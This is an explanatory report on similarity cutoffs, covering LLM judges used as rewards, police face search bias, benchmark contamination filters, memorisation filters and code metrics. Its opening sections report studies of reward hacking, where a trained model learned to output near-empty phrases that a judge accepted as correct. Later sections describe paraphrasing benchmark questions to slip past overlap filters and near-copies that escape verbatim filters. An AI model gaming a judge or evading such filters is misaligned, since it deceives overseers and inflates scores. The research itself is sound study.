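A language model can also judge whether an answer matches the reference. Unlike BLEU, it can match answers that mean the same thing but are worded differently. Developers use such judges as rewards when answers are too varied for a simple rule to check. The judge usually gives a yes or no, so each decision works like a cutoff and can produce false accepts.

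Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered a loophole when one of their training runs collapsed. The model had stopped solving problems and wrote only a few words that normally introduce a solution, which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept accepting as correct.

The researchers then gave various judges ten nearly empty responses, such as stock opening phrases and single punctuation marks, as answers to five sets of questions. They also measured how closely most of the judges agreed with people on ordinary answers, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

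| Judge | Average false accepts | Worst case | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM-7B (repaired) | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, but accepted nearly empty responses over four times as often. An ordinary meta-evaluation would not have revealed this problem, because few ordinary answers are nearly empty.

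To repair the judge, Zhao and colleagues generated solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it wrong. They added these examples to 160,000 existing ones and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the whole set. Most of the improvement came from the existing examples, since Multi-sub RM, an earlier judge trained on those alone, already had an average false-accept rate of 1.1%. The new examples removed most of the remaining false accepts without making the judge noticeably worse on ordinary answers. They included none of the test responses, so the repair also worked on new responses of a similar kind.

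Other remedies were less reliable. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote lowered the average rate for Qwen2.5-72B to 50.9%, but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B to 40.4%. Leaving the question out of the prompt cut the larger model's rate on school arithmetic from 87.6% to zero. On general reasoning, where a judge often needs the question, the rate only fell from 62.3% to 50.1%.

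What a model learns to exploit depends on how often it already produces a kind of bad answer, as well as on how often the judge wrongly accepts it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) multiplied these two rates for each kind of empty answer, using the starting model's rate of producing it. With 256 answers per training step, a pattern that appears in 2% of answers and that the judge accepts half the time produces about 2.6 undeserved rewards per step. In all 12 main runs where the model learned to exploit the judge, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest product. That pattern also had the highest acceptance rate in only six of those runs.

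The starting model produced such patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers and did not learn to exploit the judge within 300 steps on its own. The researchers therefore planted the patterns in its earlier training, so their runs show which loophole the model exploits first rather than how often exploitation happens in practice. The more accurate of two related judges was also easier to exploit. On hard problems, the model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in only one.

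Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. GRPO compares each answer with others to the same prompt, and on a hard problem an accepted empty answer may be the only one in its group to earn a reward. In a group of eight, that answer then gets more than four times the weight it would get if six had been accepted. BLEUBERI also trained on hard prompts, but BLEU gives partial credit, so a mediocre real answer usually scores above an empty one.

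## Face search and the choice of a match cutoff

Police use face search to identify someone in a photograph, such as a frame from a shop's security camera. A program compares the photograph with every picture in a gallery, for example of people the police have arrested, and returns those whose similarity score reaches a cutoff. The score is meant to measure whether two pictures show the same person. Even if nobody optimises the score, a cutoff that is nearly always right for a single pair of pictures can produce false matches in almost every search of a gallery of millions.

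### From a photograph to a score

The program finds the face, often by locating the eyes, and shifts the picture to put the face in a standard position. A neural network then turns the face into a vector called an embedding. Developers train the network on several photographs each of many people, so that it gives similar embeddings to photographs of the same person and different embeddings to those of different people.

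A common way to compare two embeddings, A and B, is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (A · B) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

A · B multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖A‖ is the length of A. Real embeddings contain many numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If one photograph has the embedding (0.6, 0.8) and another has (0.8, 0.6), both lengths are 1, so the similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A third photograph with the embedding (1, 0) has a similarity of only 0.6 to the first.

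Two photographs of one person may differ in lighting, angle and expression, which lowers their similarity score, while two strangers may look alike. The scores of same-person and different-person pairs therefore overlap, and a cutoff within the overlap makes both kinds of mistake. The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that reach the cutoff and are wrongly accepted. The false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that fall below the cutoff. Raising the cutoff lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate.

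### Two pictures or ten million

Suppose the false match rate is one in a million. That is very safe for unlocking a phone, where the program compares a face with its owner's. A search of a gallery makes one comparison for each of its N pictures. If the person is not in the gallery and the comparisons are independent,

chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N

At a false match rate of one in a million, a search of 100,000 pictures has about a 10% chance of producing at least one false match. A search of 10 million should produce about ten, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 22,000. To bring the chance of any false match back to 10% in the larger gallery, the false match rate would have to be about one in 100 million.

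A face search is a form of best-of-n selection, with the faces in the gallery as the n candidates. If the scores of different-person pairs follow a normal distribution, a false match rate of one in a million puts the cutoff 4.75 standard deviations above their average. The formula used earlier for the best of 100 outputs gives an expected score of 4.4 standard deviations above average for the most similar of 100,000 strangers, and 5.3 for the most similar of 10 million. So the most similar stranger usually scores below the cutoff in the smaller gallery and above it in the larger one.

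The false positive rate of Corsight's software, which compares faces on live video with a watchlist, rose in proportion to the size of the watchlist. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, found one false positive in 5,700 searches with a watchlist of 18,000 pictures, and one in 57,000 with 1,800. Both work out at about one false match per 100 million comparisons.

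The share of matches that are correct also depends on the base rate, which here means the share of searches that are for people in the gallery. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that London's Metropolitan Police had 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25, of which 10 were false. If people on the watchlist had been 100 times rarer in the crowds, the same software and cutoff would have produced about 21 true alerts and still about 10 false ones, so about a third of alerts would have been wrong.

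### A test of the police search program

The UK's Police National Database includes about 19 million pictures of people in custody, and police search them about 25,000 times a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. They use version 5.5 of Cognitec's search program, FaceVACS-DBScan ID.

The most detailed evidence on errors in face search comes from the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The test used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, and a gallery of about 180,000 pictures, nearly all of them real custody photographs. The gallery had about 30,000 pictures each of Asian women, Asian men, Black women, Black men, White women and White men.

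Without a cutoff, the program ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. But a search without a cutoff returns somebody even when the right person is absent, so the laboratory also ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the gallery. In the table, the hit rate is the share of searches for people in the gallery that found them, and the false positive rate is the share of searches for absent people that returned someone. The last two columns are calculated from these rates and show, among searches that returned a match, the share in which the person was in the gallery.

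| Cutoff | Hit rate | False positive rate | Person present, base rate 50% | Person present, base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 98% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 97% | 80% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 88% | 46% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 75% | 25% |

Lowering the cutoff from 0.80 to 0.70 finds less than one extra person for every hundred who are in the gallery, but makes false positives 12 times as common.

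Even the result in the top row does not rule out false positives in a national database. Zero false positives in 3,914 searches is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.08%. The police gallery is about 100 times as large as the test gallery, so if false positives grow in proportion, up to about 8% of searches for people who are not in the gallery could return a false match. The uncertainty is greater still because the test searched for the same 401 people repeatedly.

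### One cutoff and unequal errors

The averages hide large differences between groups.

| Group | False positives at 0.70 | False positives at 0.80 | Hit rate at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 48.0% | 3.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 5.3% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 83.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 92.1% |
| White men | 8.4% | 0.0% | 90.5% |

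Age mattered too. At 0.80, the false positive rate was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

A small difference in typical scores can cause a large difference in errors, because the cutoff lies far in the tail of the distribution. Suppose scores for pairs of different people are normally distributed with the same spread in two groups, but average one standard deviation higher in one group. If the cutoff is five standard deviations above the lower average, it is only four above the higher one. The false match rates are then about 0.3 and 32 per million, a ratio of 110, which a comparison of average scores would not reveal.

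*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, a December 2025 investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, reported that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for White women at certain settings. The laboratory's figures at a cutoff of 0.80 support this, but the ratio is very uncertain. The false positive rate for White people as a whole was 0.04% with a standard error of 0.04%, as would happen if a single volunteer had caused all their false positives. Even so, the difference between White people and the other two groups is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

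Raising the cutoff to 0.90 removed the false positives in the test but made hit rates unequal. The program found 97.9% of Asian people, 91.3% of White people and 86.9% of Black people. A false positive can make an innocent person in the gallery a suspect, while a miss leaves the person in the photograph unidentified.

The people the program wrongly returns usually belong to the same group as the person in the photograph. To see who would be affected in practice, the National Physical Laboratory reweighted its searches to match the ethnicity and gender of people arrested in England and Wales. At a cutoff of 0.70, Black women were 9% of the top false candidates but only about 1% of those arrests. White men were 29% of the false candidates and 69% of the arrests.

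These shares still assume a gallery with equal numbers from each group. If the national database has the same mix as the arrests, it holds about 13 million pictures of White men, over 400 times as many as in the test, but only about 190,000 of Black women, about six times as many as in the test. More pictures mean more chances of a false match, so the disparity in real searches could be quite different from the test's.

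### Worse photographs

The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well framed, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. Police searches often start from images taken by security cameras, dashcams or doorbell cameras. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that accuracy is much lower and harder to measure on surveillance images, and that errors seem far more common for some groups than for others.

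The same cutoff can give different results in different conditions. At a cutoff of 55 on its own scale, the Corsight software found 89% of people on the watchlist in the laboratory's test. It found 50.7% at that cutoff in a trial that Essex Police ran with paid actors, according to Biometric Update. Image quality may not explain the whole gap, since people in a crowd can also turn away or walk behind someone.

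A cutoff chosen on good photographs may be wrong for poor ones, and the laboratory advises that police may need to adjust it to their images. Statistical methods can set a cutoff with a guaranteed error rate, but only if the test cases resemble the cases the cutoff will be used on. Police also cannot reuse a cutoff from another program. Essex Police said it would use 0.6 or above to equalise false positives, but campaigners pointed out that the figure came from a test of NEC's software, not the Corsight software the force was using.

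### Raising the cutoff and lowering it again

The Home Office learned of the problem well before the public did. In a written answer to Parliament, *Police*, the minister Sarah Jones (2026) said the laboratory shared draft findings of a potential bias in March 2024. In another minister's written answer, *Biometrics*, Lord Hanson (2025) said that ministers first heard of it in October 2024 and that the final report arrived in April 2025. The Home Office published the report on 4 December 2025.

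Wilding and Boffey obtained documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the UK's police forces. They report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and that the council then ordered a higher cutoff but reversed the decision a month later. Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which summarises an official inspection published in November 2026, states that the council told chief constables of the change in November 2024 and lowered the cutoff later that month. Both accounts could be right if the council ordered the increase in October.

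According to the documents, the higher cutoff greatly reduced the bias by race, age and gender. But the share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%, and forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". At 25,000 searches a month, the number with a potential match would fall from 14,000 to 3,500.

Whether the reversal was reasonable depends largely on how many of the lost matches were correct, which neither account gives. The inspectors found that false positives and successful matches both fell. In the laboratory's test, raising the cutoff from 0.80 to 0.90 lowered the hit rate by only about 7 percentage points. The much larger drop from 56% to 14% could mean that most of the lost matches were false, or that poor photographs give many true matches low scores, so that a strict cutoff discards them. The police complaint is evidence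 of fewer leads, but a count of leads includes false ones.

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, told Wilding and Boffey that the decision raised the question of whether face search is useful only to those who accept its biases. In March 2026, Jones gave the official explanation that a chief constable sets one cutoff for all forces on the council's behalf, to balance fairness between groups against finding true matches, and that the Home Office issues no guidance on where to set it.

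Neither the Home Office nor the council would tell the journalists which cutoff was used. The Home Office said that when a person is in the gallery, the program finds them in over 99% of searches at the operational setting. In the laboratory's results, the hit rate was 99.0% at 0.80 and 97.4% at 0.85, so the setting was probably about 0.80 or lower. The Home Office described the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances", but at 0.80 the laboratory found statistically significant differences in false positives by ethnicity, gender and age.

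### The human check

The Home Office's main defence is that people, not the program, make the decisions. A trained user and an investigating officer must both look at each potential match and find other evidence before acting on it. The laboratory did not test this human review. It may be harder than it sounds, because a search of 19 million pictures selects the strangers who look most like the person in the photograph.

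The inspection found weaknesses in these safeguards. According to Biometric Update, investigators did not always seek other evidence before acting, and about a third of officers either wrongly thought a match counts as legal evidence of identification or were unsure. HMICFRS's own statement, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, adds that less experienced investigators were among those who did not always understand the need for further enquiries.

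The inspectors could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. According to the council's documents, forces had reported no such arrests from searches of the national database by November 2025. But *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a letter to the Home Secretary from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, cites allegations that facial recognition errors had led to wrongful arrests of men from ethnic minorities. The committee asks how the government tracks such cases.

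### The replacement

The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only shortly before the report came out. In the office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police.

The government's remedy is a new program from the company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test of the program on the same photographs. With any cutoff between 3,052 and 3,981 on Idemia's scale, the program found every person who was in the gallery and returned nobody when the person was absent. Same-person and different-person scores no longer overlapped on these photographs, so cutoffs in that range produced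 no errors for any group.

At cutoffs outside that range, error rates again differed between groups. At a cutoff of 2,010, the false positive rate was 8.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 2.8% for those over 41. At 7,727, the program found 95.3% of Black men but 90.2% of Black women. With poorer photographs and a gallery 100 times as large, the range without errors would probably shrink and might disappear. The parliamentary committee asked whether police would have to stay within settings that show no significant bias.

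Upgrading the existing program might also have helped. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* quotes Cognitec as saying that later versions are more accurate and much less biased, but the laboratory's report covers only the old version.

The Home Office planned to test the Idemia program with police in early 2026, but in late March the test was still months away. It now plans to make the program available to forces in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. It also plans a law that would require independent evidence that such systems do not discriminate, and a regulator with the power to pause their use. In November 2026, the campaign group Big Brother Watch objected that police were still using the old program at biased settings.

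## Text-overlap filters for leaked test questions and memorised passages

Developers test language models on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. A model can score well by remembering questions that were in its training data, so developers compare that data with the benchmarks and delete any training text that is too similar. The filter accepts text whose similarity score stays below a cutoff, unlike a face search, which accepts pictures whose score reaches the cutoff. The target is text that gives no unfair help with the test, and a false accept is a leaked question that looks different enough to pass.

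Developers also use these filters to stop a finished model from repeating passages of its training data. In both uses, rewording can lower the score without changing the information the text reveals.

### Matching runs of words

The usual method takes every run of n consecutive words in a test question (an n-gram) and searches the training data for it. Some developers count tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, collected the rules that developers have published, including these:

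| Model | Shared text that counts as a match |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | run of 13 |
| GPT-4 | 50 characters in a row |
| Qwen | run of 13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | run of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | run of 20, plus checks for exact and partial copies |

Of the nine models in their survey, only Gemini 2.5 had a documented check for similar meaning, and Google gave no details of it.

Some filters require more than one match before they delete training text. *Rufus-Air* (2026) takes about 20 evenly spaced eight-word phrases from each test question and deletes any training conversation that contains at least half of them. *Olmo 3* (2025) saves time by checking each document only at regular intervals. When it finds a match, it counts the neighbouring runs of words that also match and deletes the document if there are too many.

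Matching on shorter runs of text catches more copies but also more coincidences. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of two questions about different algebra theorems that a filter can wrongly match because both offer the same four options, from "True, True" to "False, True".

### A leak that passes and an innocent question that fails

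The first row of this table is an invented test question. The other two are texts that might occur in training data.

| Text | Longest run shared with the test question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "A baker makes 48 rolls each morning, keeps 6 for her family and sells the rest in bags of 7 for 3 euros a bag. How much does she earn each day?" | – | 18 euros |
| "Every day Tom's bakery turns out four dozen rolls. He takes half a dozen home and packs the others into bags of seven, priced at €3. What are his daily takings?" | 2 words | 18 euros |
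| "A farmer picks 90 pears each day, keeps 5 for her family and sells the rest in the market. How many pears does she sell in a week?" | 8 words | 595 pears |

The bakery question has the same numbers, steps and answer as the test question, but they share no run of words longer than "bags of". An eight-word rule would keep the bakery question and delete the harmless question about pears, while a 13-word rule would keep both. To catch the bakery question, a rule would have to flag shared two-word runs, which would flag nearly all English text.

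*K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models and an eight-token filter, warns that the filter will not find paraphrased or translated questions. The highest contamination rate it reports for any dataset, 0.026% of documents, therefore counts only recognisable copies.

### Near-duplicates and embeddings

Near-duplicate filters compare whole documents. A common score is the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct runs of words that two documents share divided by the number of distinct runs that appear in either. Computing it for every pair in a large dataset would take too long, so programs estimate it by hashing, as in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*.

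One such method, MinHash, puts all possible runs in a random order and records which of each document's runs comes first. Each run found in either document is equally likely to come first overall, and the two documents' first runs match only if that run is in both. The chance of a match is therefore the Jaccard similarity, which the program estimates by counting matches over, for example, 128 random orders. This is fast, but the bakery question still scores 0 on runs of eight words because it shares none with the test question.

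Comparing embeddings can catch the bakery question, because embeddings reflect meaning as well as wording. But the pear question is also about someone who keeps some food and sells the rest, so it may score nearly as high. Lowering the cutoff catches more paraphrases but also discards more text that wasn't leaked.

The right cutoff also varies by subject. Yang and colleagues compared questions within individual subjects of MMLU, a 57-subject benchmark. At a cutoff of 0.4, many unrelated algebra questions would count as leaks. A cutoff of 0.8 suits algebra but misses rephrased questions in sociology.

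Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, measured this trade-off on mathematics problems from 16 training datasets. Two reviewers compared pairs of training and test problems without seeing the similarity scores. The table covers 146 pairs set aside for the final test. The last column includes only leaks that the search for candidate pairs found, so the true shares are probably lower.

| Rule | Flagged pairs that were leaks | Leaks found |
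|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 100% | 7% |
| Word overlap | 70% | 30% |
| Word overlap, or embedding similarity of at least 0.98 | 70% | 30% |
| … at least 0.95 | 82% | 63% |
| … at least 0.90 | 67% | 88% |
| … at least 0.85 | 28% | 97% |
| … at least 0.80 | 16% | 99% |
| Language model decides unclear cases | 98% | 98% |

No embedding cutoff reached 90% in both columns, and the results varied between datasets. The published rates imply that at a cutoff of 0.95, about 97% of the extra pairs that embeddings flagged in this sample were leaks. In the study's other sample, of 448 pairs, only about a third were leaks.

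Xin also checked a sample of 59 problems that the 0.80 rule would delete and found that 52 were false positives. A developer might accept this error rate because the rule deletes less than 1% of the data. Other datasets can lose much more. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that decontamination removed 17.4% of one multilingual dataset, mostly because of false positives.

These error rates depend on what counts as a leak. Xin does not count a problem with the same structure but different numbers as a leak. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), which covers two Nvidia models, describes a filter that can delete such a problem if a language model judges that it would give an unfair advantage.

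The Nvidia researchers tested their filter on copies of benchmark questions that they had cropped, scrambled, paraphrased or translated. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, word overlap found 26% of the altered questions, embeddings found 61% and the language model found 87.5%. None produced false positives. Running a language model on every pair of texts in a large dataset is not feasible, so the filter sends it only pairs with an embedding similarity of at least 0.75 or a word overlap of at least 0.5, and never filters out the rest. The filter therefore still depends on a similarity cutoff, but the cutoff is now low enough that most paraphrases reach the model.

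### A small model with GPT-4's scores

In 2023, Yang and colleagues showed that an undetected leak could raise a much weaker model's scores close to GPT-4's or above them. They had a language model rephrase the questions in several benchmarks, then trained Llama 2 models on the rephrased versions. The 13-billion-parameter model rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. CodeLlama, a related model of the same size, rose from 36.0% to 81.1% on the programming benchmark HumanEval, where GPT-4 scored 67.0%.

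A ten-word overlap filter caught none of the rephrased questions in the three MMLU subjects checked. The test was a deliberate worst case, in which the models trained on the rephrased MMLU questions 16 times. It shows that leaked questions can pass the filter and still teach a model the answers, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

### Semantic duplicates in real training data

Spiesberger and colleagues looked for such leaks in the public training data of Olmo 3. They searched all the data from the later stages of training and 1% of the much larger pretraining data. For each test question, they took the 100 texts with the most similar embeddings from each of five datasets. They then had a language model judge whether each text was a semantic duplicate, meaning that learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test question.

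At least one semantic duplicate turned up for 75.9% of the test problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks. The most effective published filter tested on the confirmed duplicates, GPT-4's 50-character rule, caught 6.5% of those for CodeForces and 0.3% of those for MBPP. All the tested filters combined caught 10.9% and 0.6%, respectively.

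One reason for these low rates is that the Olmo team had already filtered its data by matching runs of words, so duplicates that such filters catch were less likely to remain. Many of the duplicates were also not paraphrases. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two problems were worded differently but solved by the same algorithm. For example, one MBPP task is to compute the volume of a sphere, and its duplicate is a one-line function that does so, of a kind that any large collection of code will contain.

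Spiesberger and colleagues consider their figures lower bounds, because the judge missed some duplicates and they did not check more distant texts. But false matches could also make the figures too high. Each question had up to 500 candidates, and one false match is enough to count it as leaked. A manual check found that the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates. A stronger model rechecked every match, which should have removed many of these errors, but the true figure could still be below the reported 100%.

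### How much the duplicates raise scores

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues used MuSR, a benchmark of murder mysteries with no semantic duplicates in the data they had searched. They generated four duplicates for each of 125 questions and mixed them into a training set of 10,000 examples. A clean training set had ordinary examples instead. After ten passes through the data, the models trained with duplicates led the clean ones by these margins, in percentage points:

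| Model | Questions with duplicates | Other MuSR questions |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 | 11.4 |

The models improved on questions that had no duplicates in training, so they had learned something about this type of puzzle and not only memorised answers. Whether that counts as cheating depends on what the benchmark is for, but it is a problem if readers take the score as a sign of general reasoning. For Olmo 3, part of the lead on the other questions came from the clean model getting worse late in training.

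The number of duplicates was meant to be realistic, but it came from MBPP, whose simple tasks have far more natural duplicates than harder benchmarks do. Leaks could therefore raise scores much less on a hard benchmark.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Olmo 3 on texts that had embeddings close to those of MuSR questions but were not duplicates, and its accuracy stayed at about 66%. Lowering the similarity cutoff to also delete non-duplicate text on the same subject therefore does little to make a test fairer.

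### Blocking memorised passages

A language model can also repeat parts of its training data, which may contain private information or copyrighted text. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a filter that checks each new token before the model outputs it. If the token would complete a run of ten tokens that occurs in the training data, the model has to choose another. In their experiments, the filter checked only for runs that occurred at least ten times in that data.

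The filter prevented exact copying of those runs, but the models often produced close variants with a misspelled word, different spacing or "&" in place of "and". GitHub's programming assistant Copilot, which had its own filter against copying public code, did the same. It also reproduced a famous function from the video game Quake when the researchers gave it a prompt with French variable names.

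To include inexact copies, Ippolito and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if its BLEU score against the original was above 0.75. Without any filter, they found up to twice as many memorised passages this way as with exact matching. They chose the cutoff by looking at examples, and warn that it probably includes some passages people would not consider copied and misses some that they would.

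A worked example shows how the two cutoffs interact. Suppose a model has memorised the next 50 tokens of a passage, and the filter forces it to change tokens 1, 11, 21, 31 and 41. No run of ten is left, but 45 of the 50 tokens are the same. If the replacements occur nowhere in the original,

BLEU = (45/50 × 40/49 × 35/48 × 30/47)^¼ ≈ 0.76

The passage gets through the filter but counts as memorised under the BLEU rule. If the model also changes token 46, BLEU falls to 0.71 and the passage passes both tests, although 88% of it is still copied.

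More recent work measures how likely a model is to produce a near copy. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) tested Llama 2 models on novels including *The Great Gatsby*. Some passages had a measured probability of 0 for an exact copy but 0.82 or 0.86 for a version within five edits. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) describes a way to set a cutoff for such probabilities by computing them for text outside the training data and counting only higher values as memorisation. This guards against mistaking a predictable phrase for a remembered one.

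### Near misses and text pushed under the cutoff

Some text scores just below a cutoff by chance. The pear question shares eight words with the test question because people often write such sentences, and the overlap doesn't depend on the filter's rule. For text like this, developers can estimate the error rate from a sample, as Xin did.

That estimate does not apply when a system produces text to get past the filter. In 2023, Yang and colleagues deliberately did this by running each rephrased question through a filter and, if the filter caught it, asking for another version, up to a set number of attempts. Repeated attempts can get past even a good filter. The Nvidia researchers' combined filter caught 97% of paraphrased Terminal-Bench questions, but nobody had rewritten them to avoid it. If each new version had an independent 3% chance of passing, at least one of 50 versions would pass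 78% of the time. Real attempts at the same question are not independent, so this is only a rough guide.

This can also happen without anyone intending it. Spiesberger and colleagues note that developers now often create training data by rewriting existing text on a large scale. If some of the originals are test questions, the filter removes the rewrites it can detect and leaves the others in the training data.

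Text altered to pass an overlap filter can be detectable because its scores shift with the cutoff. The filter that Ippolito and colleagues built intervenes only when a tenth matching token is about to appear, so memorised passages tend to come out in matching runs of up to nine tokens. With a limit of 20, the runs could reach 19. An unusual number of texts just under the limit is therefore a warning sign, especially if the cluster moves when the limit changes. This check would miss the bakery question, because its longest shared run is far below any limit in use.

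## Program code that resembles a reference, passes its tests or works

Text filters miss reworded copies because wording can change while the meaning stays the same. Program code has the same problem, and a tiny change in its text can also completely change what it does. But developers can run code to see what it does, which isn't possible with most text.

Evaluators can judge code written by language models by how closely its text resembles a reference program, by whether it gives the right results on a sample of inputs, or by whether it does its job for the people who use it. The first two are meant to estimate the third. Tests do this much better than textual resemblance, but a program that passes its tests can still fail on other inputs, and retrying until a program passes makes such programs more common.

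### One changed character

This short Python function returns the largest number in a list:

```
def largest(numbers):
    best = numbers[0]
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

Changing `>` to `<` makes the code return the smallest number instead of the largest. Edit similarity is 1 minus the number of single-character changes that turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. One of 123 characters differs, so the edit similarity is 0.99. BLEU, which counts shared runs of up to four words, gives 0.90 if each name and symbol counts as a word.

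| Change to the function | Edit similarity | BLEU | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| `>` becomes `<` | 0.99 | 0.90 | The smallest number |
| The second line becomes `best = 0` | 0.93 | 0.79 | The largest number, or 0 if all are negative |
| The body becomes `return max(numbers)` | under 0.4 | 0.12 | The largest number |

Both scores rank the three versions in exactly the wrong order. The version in the middle row would also pass any set of tests that doesn't include a list of only negative numbers.

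Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, tried to improve on BLEU by combining four scores. The first two are BLEU itself and a version that gives more weight to keywords such as "if" and "return". The third compares the grammatical structure of the two programs, and the fourth compares their data flow, or which variables get their values from which others. In one of their examples, a function that returns x when it should return y gets a BLEU of 95 out of 100 and a perfect score for structure, but its data flow differs. CodeBLEU scores also matched ratings by ten programmers more closely than BLEU scores did. But reversing the comparison in the function above changes neither the structure nor the data flow, so with equal weights the broken version would score about 0.97 on CodeBLEU, even higher than on BLEU.

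*Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics* (2025) tested how much code evaluation scores depend on appearance, using 1,000 pairs of a slow program and a faster one that does the same thing. A score that measures what programs do should be the same for every pair, but CodeBLEU rose and fell with the similarity of the two programs' text (rank correlation 0.87).

The best-known evidence comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex model and HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. For each problem, the researchers compared the BLEU scores of the model's correct and incorrect programs. The scores overlapped heavily, so they concluded that a higher BLEU score may not mean more correct programs. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*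 (2021) also found little correlation between BLEU and correctness, and noted that renaming variables is enough to remove much of the textual overlap between two otherwise identical programs.

### Partial matches in decompilation

A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into machine instructions. A decompiler turns machine instructions back into source code, which can help analysts understand malware or fans rebuild an old game. Because the original program still exists, researchers can compile the recovered code and compare its instructions and behaviour with the original's.

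*Beyond BLEU* (2026) compared BLEU scores with program behaviour for a language model that turns machine instructions into source code. Programs whose recompiled instructions scored above 0.9 against the original often behaved differently from it, and programs that scored below 0.7 often behaved correctly.

Matching decompilation aims for source code that compiles to exactly the original instructions. A match percentage shows how close an attempt is. In *Echo*, Bi, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested several systems on 62 functions from Mirai, which is real malware. The similarity in this table is 1 minus the edit distance between the original and recompiled lists of instructions.

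| System | Average similarity | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, one try | 58% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.6, up to 20 tries | 69% | 12.9% |
| Echo without a general language model | 76% | 29.0% |
| Echo | 82% | 35.5% |

The partial score is informative on average, since it ranks the systems in the same order as exact matches do. Across about 30,000 candidates for other functions, those closer to the original also passed tests more often. But an individual near match can be wrong. In one case, the compiled code differed from the original only in a few constants, but the function checked for multiples of 3 and 5 instead of 11 and 13.

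Optimising the match percentage directly can also lead away from a full match. In *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games*, Chris Lewis describes rebuilding the game Snowboard Kids 2 with the language model Claude. For functions that were already more than 95% matched, Lewis added a permuter, a program that tries huge numbers of small changes and keeps those that raise the percentage. Lewis's later post, *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation*, explains that a change could raise the percentage by deleting a function call that was in the original, which someone would eventually have to put back. Lewis removed the permuter after Claude treated such oddities as clues and built on them.

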